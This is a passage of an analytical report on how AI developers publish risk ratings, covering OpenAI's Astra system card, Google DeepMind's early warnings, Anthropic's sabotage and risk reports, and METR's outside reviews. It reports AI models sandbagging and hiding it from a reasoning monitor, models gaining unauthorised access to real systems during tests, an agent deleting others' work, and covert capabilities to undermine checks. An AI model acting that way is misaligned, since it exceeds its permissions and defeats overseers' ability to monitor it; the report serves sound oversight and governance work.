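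The argument that Astra falls short of Critical in biology is easier to follow. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design and published a threshold for each. Astra came closest to the threshold on predicting which altered virus shells will package properly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Outsiders can check how that score changes in the next system card. OpenAI says it found most of these thresholds hard to set and expects to change them. If it does, it should report the next model's results against both the old and new thresholds, so readers can tell whether the model or the threshold changed.

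OpenAI rates Astra below High in self-improvement. The High threshold is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from the company's own experiments. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't state the threshold in the text, so it could be 33 bugs or 40. An appendix to the same card describes the result as below the *Critical* threshold, which is a much weaker claim. This is probably a drafting error, but readers can't correct it without the number, and self-improvement is the category that matters most for how fast everything else changes.

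Every finding that Astra is below a threshold also assumes that the model was trying to do well, but OpenAI doesn't mention this assumption where it explains the ratings. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. It has not reported Astra doing this unprompted in the tests behind the ratings.

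### What "we cannot rule it out" tells a reader

OpenAI used the same approach for earlier models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also says the company is "treating" its models as High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

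The formula combines a statement of uncertainty ("we don't know whether the model can do this") with a decision ("we will act as if it can"). The decision is often sound, because a developer that waited for proof before adding safeguards would add them too late. In Astra's case, the precaution turned out to be justified within weeks. But readers learn very little from the formula about the probability of harm.

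Suppose a company treats a model as High whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that the model meets the threshold. All the figures below are invented.

| Model | Chance that it meets the threshold | Treatment | Yearly chance of severe harm if it does | Overall yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | High, strong safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% |
| B | 95% | High, strong safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 0.095% |
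| C | 4% | Not High, weaker safeguards | 1 in 100 | 0.04% |

A and B are both rated High, though B is about 16 times as dangerous. C has a lower rating but is nearly seven times as dangerous as A, because it fell just short of High and so the stricter safeguards don't apply to it. A reader who took "High" to mean "more likely to cause a disaster" would wrongly conclude that A is more dangerous than C.

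OpenAI could fix most of this by publishing the first column. A statement such as "We think it is about 30% likely that the model meets the threshold" would distinguish weak suspicion from near certainty. Outsiders could also check how accurate such estimates were over many models and thresholds, and Astra's cyber rating would already have supplied one data point.

OpenAI treats its test scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with better methods might get more out of it. It also says that failing some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though passing them doesn't prove that it has. But a lower bound alone can't rule out greater ability, so this argument works only if the test is easier than the real task and the testers got nearly everything they could out of the model. Both assumptions may be reasonable, and both would belong on a list of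 cruxes.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company's early-warning tests have an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case, and a governance body must approve it before general release.

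In mid-2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, an intermediate step, but had not reached the critical level. It thought later versions might reach that level within a few months, and it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

This is more informative than "we cannot rule it out", because Google separates what it believes about the current model from what it expects of the next ones. Google also gives a rough date for what it expects, so the statement is nearly a forecast, but it gives no probability, and a claim that something "might" happen is hard to prove wrong. When a model does well enough to set off an alert, someone still has to decide that it is below the critical level, and readers most need to see the reasoning behind that decision.

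### How much companies disclose in general

Outside comparisons suggest the gaps are common across the industry. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 use discretionary phrases for important steps, and OpenAI's "holistic judgment" leaves similar room for discretion. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

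A company could do well on both comparisons without explaining any of its risk ratings, so neither quite measures the proposed practice. The framework review covers companies' promises, and much of the index covers matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models.

### The case for saying less

OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property. With Astra, for example, it withheld the names of the products that the model broke into, because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts. It published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, leaving out what could help attackers.

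These are good reasons to withhold those details, but a company can usually state a crux without them. For example, "We would lower the biological rating if novices with the model did no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine" mentions no pathogen or method, and "We would return to High if outside testers could not reproduce either attack" doesn't identify the browser.

Cruxes about safeguards are harder to publish safely. If a company wrote that its rating depended on one particular filter, attackers would know what to target first. Yet OpenAI already publishes such facts. The system card states that its new monitoring for misaligned behaviour doesn't cover one of the interfaces through which programmers can use Astra, and that on another it can't automatically pause certain requests. A crux such as "we would withdraw the model if our monitors missed a serious unauthorised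 action in real use" reveals much less. For the few conditions that are dangerous to publish, the company could tell readers that they exist and show them to an outside reviewer.

Commercial secrecy is the better argument for withholding the self-improvement threshold, because a rival could learn something from knowing how close OpenAI thinks it is to automating its own research. But OpenAI has already published the score of 32 bugs out of 41, and a rival can probably learn more from that than from the threshold.

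The remaining objection is that companies release models often and writing out the reasoning takes time. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it gave frequent releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests. A long report can delay a launch, but a list of three cruxes shouldn't. OpenAI wrote its August announcement within a day of its decision. It also keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card, with entries on September 9, 22 and 29, so it is already used to posting updates and has a place for regular ones.

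In the governance framework it published in May, OpenAI says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". It wrote this to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, and does not promise to make the conditions public. OpenAI should therefore already have a list of these conditions for Astra, and it could publish any that would not help an attacker.

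## Anthropic's risk reports from 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of conditions that would undermine its risk judgements, which OpenAI doesn't promise to do. The list appears at the end of a trial version of what became Anthropic's risk reports, and it comes close to what the proposal asks for. Anthropic has since reported more often and admitted more mistakes, but by April 2026 it had replaced the list with a single paragraph.

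### The pilot and its thirteen claims

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced the pilot report as practice for requirements the company might later place on itself. In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls such actions sabotage. The report doesn't cover people who deliberately use the model to cause harm.

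Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" based on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine routes to harm and found that a leak of its own confidential information was the hardest to rule out, but also the furthest removed from a catastrophe. It gave no probability because it thought the routes were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one.

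The report ends with a table of "load-bearing" claims, which would undermine the conclusion if they were false. For each claim, the table gives an example of a circumstance that would put it in doubt until Anthropic had investigated further. The shortened version below adds a last column, which is not Anthropic's and is only a judgement about who would probably find out about the circumstance.

| Claim | What would undermine it | Who would notice |
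|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used new model | A newly trained model goes into broad use, even inside the company | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic knows of no further coherent harmful goals | A new audit has worrying results | Mainly Anthropic |
| The audit would find dangerous goals | A test model gets through the whole audit, or an audited model does something egregious | Outsiders too |
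| Tests of ability would detect skill at deception | A model fails less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests | Outsiders too |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, or far more of it happens outside readable text | Outsiders too |
| The model isn't much weaker than its training would suggest | Its skill at risky tasks peaks early in training, then declines for no clear reason | Anthropic only |
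| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a risky setting | Anthropic only |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one such area, and no expert checks it closely | Anthropic only |
| Security makes it hard to plant hidden flaws in software | A model of similar ability manages it | Mainly Anthropic |
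| Security makes it hard to copy the model out of the company | A model of similar ability manages it | Mainly Anthropic |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government using Claude relies on any such system in this way | Outsiders too |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't stop it | Outsiders too |
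| Progress is gradual | A new model has five times as many practice runs in training, or gains as much as from five times the computing power | Anthropic only |

Some of these conditions are unusually precise because they include numbers. Staff can check a figure such as 25, whereas "many forms of monitoring" is vague. But outsiders can't check four of the thirteen conditions, which depend on facts that only Anthropic has. Anthropic could have made those four useful to the public by regularly reporting the figures, such as the number of staff with a view of each model.

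The conditions specify when the report stops applying, but not whether the risk would then be higher or lower. A model with five times as much training might be safer, for example. The conditions are more like an expiry date than cruxes. Anthropic applied them immediately and decided that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which it had already released. Readers could therefore learn from the pilot itself that it was out of date for the company's newest models on the day it appeared.

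### Regular reports under the third policy

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic published a second report of this kind, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The company judged the model to be below a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) agreed with the risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

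Two weeks later, the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to produce risk reports regularly. The first of these reports also came out in February. Its chapter on sabotage opens with the same two claims as the Opus 4.6 report, one about what experience with earlier models suggests and one about the tests of the new model's alignment. A separate chapter covers automated research, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the chapter didn't adequately support its verdict.

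The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, and each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report described the situation 30 days before its release, while the pilot came out ten weeks after the end of its main evidence. If Anthropic publicly releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered, it must publish an analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

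Anthropic's policy requires each report to give the company's reasoning on every threat, make an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Each report must also cover important ways in which the company's safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and what this meant for the risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to name an observation that would change a rating.

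Anthropic can redact text for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version were misleading.

The policy requires external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions prevent a reasonable outside researcher from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders normally decide whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but had not done so when the August report came out.

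In August Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, so the rule didn't apply. METR later thought it plausible that they had crossed it. A company's rating can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company has to check it.

### What replaced the list

In the April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, the section "Observations that could change our risk assessment" is the single paragraph described earlier, where Anthropic warns that the findings may not carry over to later models. Anthropic gave the same warning in the pilot, in the sentence that introduces the list of thirteen claims, but it left that list out of the April update.

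There could be a reasonable explanation. Several of the old thresholds were based on change since Opus 4, and Mythos Preview improved so much that it would have crossed them easily. Frequent reports also reduce the need for expiry dates, since each assessment is soon replaced. But the threshold of 25 staff did not depend on any particular model, and Anthropic could have reset the others.

The August report has more to offer. A section on limitations names four ways in which the argument about misalignment could be wrong:

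- Models may be better at hiding their behaviour than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find, and worse, than it expects.

These are real sources of uncertainty, and they take up about two of the report's 186 pages, but Anthropic doesn't specify what readers should look for. For example, "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" would be a crux if Anthropic also gave its current estimate and the level it would find worrying.

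The August report improves on the pilot by singling out the claim that models are bad at hiding their behaviour, which many of its other claims depend on. The pilot, from 2025, presented its thirteen claims in a flat list.

The report's clearest threshold is in the chapter on automated research. Anthropic gives its models problems that its staff have already solved and counts how often the models find the root cause. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Readers can compare the next result with that figure, but they have to trust a test that only Anthropic can run.

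### How the August report adds up the risk

The chapter on misalignment breaks the risk into parts and argues separately about each. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, explains the method. The total is the harm Anthropic expects from misaligned behaviour after its safeguards have done what they can:

Total risk = risk through eight known pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberate tampering

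The eight pathways are general routes to harm, such as interfering with safety research or with decisions in a major government. "Deliberate tampering" means a person or another AI system has made the model misaligned on purpose.

Anthropic then divides the risk through the eight pathways into three kinds of misalignment. Some is already known. Some may be unknown but pervasive, which means that it would affect the model's behaviour in many situations and so would probably appear in tests. Some may be unknown and appear only in particular situations, which tests could easily miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

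Risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The table shows Anthropic's verdicts, as the LessWrong post explains them.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No verdict | Somewhat low |
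| Unknown and limited to some situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

This structure makes disagreement easier. For example, thezvi rejects the "somewhat low" entry. He argues that if pervasive misalignment existed and nobody had noticed it, the company would probably not have prevented the harm either.

The table omits an important claim, Claim 1 in Anthropic's list, because it supports the evidence for the other entries. It concerns covert capabilities, which are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the company's checks and controls. Many of the other arguments have the form "we looked and found nothing", which is reassuring only if a problem would have left something to find.

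Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model without them always passes the company's checks. If a model with such goals could fool the checks one time in ten, passing would lower the chance of dangerous goals to about 0.5%. If it could fool them nine times in ten, passing would lower the chance only to about 4.5%. The same test result would be much stronger evidence against dangerous goals in the first case.

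The evidence for Claim 1 is largely that models do badly when Anthropic tests whether they can conceal what they are doing. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also hide them in the tests. Another weakness, which the report discloses, is that the reward system accidentally had access to some of the written reasoning of several models during their training. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Such access can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

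The words in the table also make the calculation hard to follow, because "high" times "low" times "low" could be a small number or a fairly large one. The report's chapter on biological weapons is more informative because it gives numbers. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

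Multiplying these figures gives a probability of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The report's overall range is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. Because each step has its own figure, thezvi could say which steps seemed wrong. He thinks that large states would be more likely to try, and that 5–20% is far too low, especially given the history of accidents. He couldn't single out steps in the chapter on misalignment, where he had to argue about what "somewhat likely" meant.

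### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published a rating of "low", citing "increased uncertainty", although its claims about misalignment lead to a rating of "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company referred to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior people had argued for each rating.

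The disclosures were two weeks old. On July 30 Anthropic had reported that its models hacked real systems three times during tests. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

A company can sensibly raise a risk rating because it trusts its argument less, even if it hasn't found a mistake in the argument. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. A company that sees a 2% chance of a flaw should put the overall risk at about 1 in 3,400. If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk more than triples, to about 1 in 920.

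But the published rating combines the forecast with the confidence in it, which a weather forecaster would keep separate. Boston's forecasters could write that they still expected one to three inches of snow but were less sure than before. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or thinks it understands them less well. The first problem calls for better safeguards and the second for better tests.

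thezvi also finds an inconsistency. Claim 8 of the report rates the risk from deliberate tampering as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" means the same thing in both places, the arguments never supported a total of "very low". Anthropic may have used the word more loosely in the claim than in the rating, but readers have no definition to check.

The explanation is incomplete as a forecast discussion. Anthropic reported what had changed and which claim the rating depends on, but it didn't quantify the new uncertainty or include in the limitations a result that would bring the rating back down or raise it further.

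*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the UK incident when it published. Anthropic had also become less confident that accidental misalignment would be easy to see, after a hack of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face that thezvi traces to failures at OpenAI. Anthropic mentioned these two specific doubts in the detail of individual claims, but it could have put them beside the rating and promised to revise the rating once staff had read the records.

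The old list would have helped here too. One of its conditions was that an audited model tries something unexpected and "egregiously misaligned" that could make one of the routes to catastrophe much more likely. People could have disagreed about whether breaking into real systems met that condition, but they would at least have been applying a standard that Anthropic had set before the incidents.

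Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, disclosed a fourth incident in records that the company's first search had missed. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so it came before both of February's "very low" ratings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

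The missed incident is a reason to worry more about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, but the much larger search, if it was reliable, eases concern about how often serious misbehaviour happens. Outsiders can't tell which should count for more in the rating.

### The correction of a February verdict

The August report also revised an earlier rating. Anthropic had rated one of its biological risks "very low" in February, but now wrote that the risk at that time had been "low" because some of its filters had not been working.

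In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that would have stopped someone dangerous.

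Anthropic later used a model to search everything people had typed on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger.

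Anthropic corrected the rating anyway. It now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Such verification is rare in AI risk reporting. Nobody could check whether "very low" was the right probability, but Anthropic could check an assumption behind it, that the company had examined every place where people could use its models without filters.

The National Hurricane Center's later analysis of Otis corrected both the forecast and the estimate of the storm's winds at the time. Anthropic's correction is like the one to the wind estimate, because the company had been wrong about the state of its own safeguards on the day it published, not about how events would turn out. Such errors are much easier to find than errors in the probability of a catastrophe, so regularly checking old assumptions would be a practical substitute for waiting to see what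 happens.

The correction had limits, because Anthropic assessed its own work and seems to have told the public roughly four months after the gap closed. The policy allows this delay, since it generally leaves such deviations for the next report, but a weather office that found a broken thermometer would normally revise its forecast without waiting for the next season. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading aimed at security specialists, calls the change "a quiet retroactive downgrade".

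Anthropic also concluded more broadly from the gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a loose prediction, which the company could make easy to check by stating how many such gaps it expects to find before the next report.

### Two readings of a long report

On a favourable reading, Anthropic disclosed a lot that it could have kept quiet. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, calls himself "a big fan" of this one. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it describes, but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. Besides the filter gap, the report describes a training run that Anthropic restarted after noticing it had accidentally taught a model to misbehave, and an unmonitored AI agent that deleted other people's work on a sensitive computer system.

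Anthropic also published criticism from its own model. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft on misalignment misrepresented or left out what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the text was candid and largely faithful, but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that revealed a lot about alignment, and suggested including a less detailed account instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not rewrite the report.

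A model is a poor judge of a report on whether that model can be trusted, a limitation acknowledged in the review. But The Next Web learned from the review that the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company". The public would know more if Anthropic had also published the arguments on each side and how many people held each view.

Critics find the reasoning weaker than the disclosures. The LessWrong post praises Anthropic for formalising the risk but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". According to the post, Anthropic's case that its eight pathways are enough amounts to saying that it tried hard to think of others. thezvi had expected stronger arguments, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He would lean towards rating it "medium".

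Anthropic has also narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that its models may give significant help to such people but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers who followed the old threshold would want to know whether the models had crossed it, just as readers of OpenAI's system cards need results against old and new thresholds.

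The report is 186 pages long, and almost all of it was new, according to thezvi. Specialist reviewers need the detail, but everyone else depends on people who read it quickly. SiliconANGLE covered the report the day it came out and described the misalignment chapter as being about "smaller hazards", although the whole chapter concerns catastrophes. Most coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating, but The Next Web considered the filter gap more serious.

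A front page listing the changes would have helped these readers more than a shorter report. It would need to include only the two ratings that changed, the reason for each change, and the automated-research rating, which stayed at "low" although Anthropic had become less confident in it. The full argument could follow for readers who want to check it.

### The August change as a forecast discussion

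As of early December 2026, the August report was the latest, and the next was due by mid-February 2027. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In August, according to Axios, the company was not slowing development broadly.

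The pause could mean that Anthropic now sees a higher risk from its current models, or that it is worried about the next ones. The policy requires an extra analysis when a new model is much more capable or risky, but not when the company makes a decision like this. Under the practice used for forecast discussions, Anthropic would have had to publish an update that day.

The example below is the author's illustration, not a text by Anthropic. It restates the August change using only facts public by mid-August. It has no threshold for changing the rating because the report's limitations don't include one.

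> We have raised our rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from VERY LOW to LOW. This rating was issued on August 14, 2026, and covers models in use on July 15. We raised it because we are less certain, although our arguments probably still support "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change. On July 30 we reported three incidents in which our models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. We had found them only by searching old records. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test. The rating depends most on our belief that models probably can't hide misbehaviour from our checks. If they can, many of our other claims fail. They may hide it better or recognise our tests more often than we think. Their behaviour may also change suddenly as they become larger, and some problems may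 appear only in situations that are hard to test. We have not yet reviewed the records of the UK incident. We have also found that our February rating for one biological risk was too low, because filters were off on some platforms for eleven months. There may be similar gaps we don't know about. The next report is due by mid-February.

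## Outside review of a published risk argument

Readers of Anthropic's risk reports usually can't see the evidence behind them. METR saw some of that evidence when it reviewed one chapter of the February 2026 report. In its review, published in May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this.

The chapter covers automated research, the danger that AI models will do so much scientific work that technology advances faster than people can manage. Anthropic worries most about research on AI itself, because faster progress there could bring many other risks sooner. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet match an entry-level researcher at the company and so was far from automating research as a whole.

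### A rating that rested on sixteen people

Tests had once supplied most of the evidence, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on them for that. Anthropic reported that the model reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. In another set it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 could have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought progress had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in this. The main support for the rating was therefore a survey of 16 technical staff.

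The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic messaged them individually to ask what they had meant. By Anthropic's account, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or on reflection thought the model was less likely to meet it. Anthropic then wrote in the report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

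METR found that sentence inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, a missing answer does not count as a "no". METR proposed more accurate wording, which said that after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

Anthropic messaged only the five people who gave worrying answers. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, in a way that made their answers too reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

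The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring result. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a stricter level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed these as minor issues. It was more concerned about whether staff could answer the question at all. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and it doubts that people judge such effects well, especially for a model they have hardly used.

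### What "under 50%" leaves open

An employee who sees a 1% chance and one who sees a 49% chance have to tick the same box. To see what this does to the rating, suppose that a model able to replace entry-level researchers would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe within a year, and that "very low" means a yearly risk of at most 1 in 1,000. Both figures are invented. The risk is then:

Yearly risk = chance that the model has the ability × chance of catastrophe if it does

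| Employee's estimate that the model has the ability | Box ticked | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Under 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 49% | Under 50% | About 1 in 200 |

Under these assumptions, the rating "very low" needs an estimate of 10% or less. The survey can't show that anyone's estimate was that low.

Unanimity doesn't solve the problem. All sixteen people were estimating the chance of the same event, so sixteen answers of "under 50%" aren't strong evidence in the way that sixteen tails in a row would be about a coin. If each of them privately thought 40%, their shared view was 40%.

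The follow-up could also change the headline without changing opinions much. Suppose the eleven put the chance that the model met the threshold at 10% and the five initially put it at 60%, for an average of about 26%. If the conversations brought the five down to 49%, the average would fall only to about 22%. Yet the company could then write that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although five of sixteen had believed it a week earlier.

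Anthropic could reply that automating all of research is much harder than replacing one junior employee, so the dangerous ability must be less likely than whatever the staff had in mind. This is a fair point, but it needs an estimate of how much less likely, and Anthropic wrote in the same chapter that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat.

METR recommended adding a survey option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

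### Why METR still agreed with the rating

Besides its objections to the survey, METR had two objections to the argument. One was that Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in several fields.

The other was that ruling out full automation isn't enough. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's own survey hints at this. The median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%, though METR's doubts about self-assessment apply to that figure too.

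METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the rating. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have counted the chapter as a success and missed that the published argument didn't support the rating.

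The August report addresses some of these objections, though it isn't clear that METR's review was the reason. According to thezvi, Anthropic now treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning, which covers acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic also looked at other fields, but the evidence there is thin. The evidence for robotics came from one interviewee, who thought AI had sped up research by 10%. By then, many engineers were saying that models might replace junior employees within several months, a possibility the February survey was supposed to rule out.

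### What a reviewer can and cannot check

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The original assesses the report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which it had left out when it described the improvements in the question. METR therefore dropped two complaints and rated the presentation of the evidence "sufficient". No revised edition of the report seems to be public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made either correction. METR advises readers to use the original review. It would have been simpler to publish only that one and update it once the corrections appeared.

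METR also saw unpublished material, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of AI progress, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. A reviewer also can't verify everything a company says in reply to questions, so a determined developer could probably game a review.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before METR could publish it, and it could have vetoed publication altogether. It approved the review without redactions. People would probably have noticed a veto, because Anthropic had let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way. The published review is quite critical, which suggests that Anthropic didn't use its power to suppress bad news. But if readers see only the reviews a company approved, they can't use those reviews alone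 to judge how much criticism it tolerates.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, often accepting the rating while criticising the argument. In October 2025, it agreed with the pilot report that the risk was low. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the evidence fairly well for clarity. METR also published a second version there, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

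METR staff have since reviewed two chapters of the August report. They agreed with the "low" rating for automated research, but their more useful point was that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Better terms are possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies, and METR says none of them had the right to approve its publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but adds that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic nevertheless had a veto over METR's review of the misalignment chapter in August.

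Reviewers can also test safeguards directly. thezvi reports that a METR staff member tried to find ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Testing can reveal problems the company hasn't written down, which a review of its written argument would probably miss.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Companies could correct factual errors in an assessment but not influence its conclusions. The six developers that have agreed to hire auditors by December 31 could adopt such terms now.

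They also want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when a key one fails. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6, for example, could lapse on the first credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

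### Whether to argue for safety or report on risk

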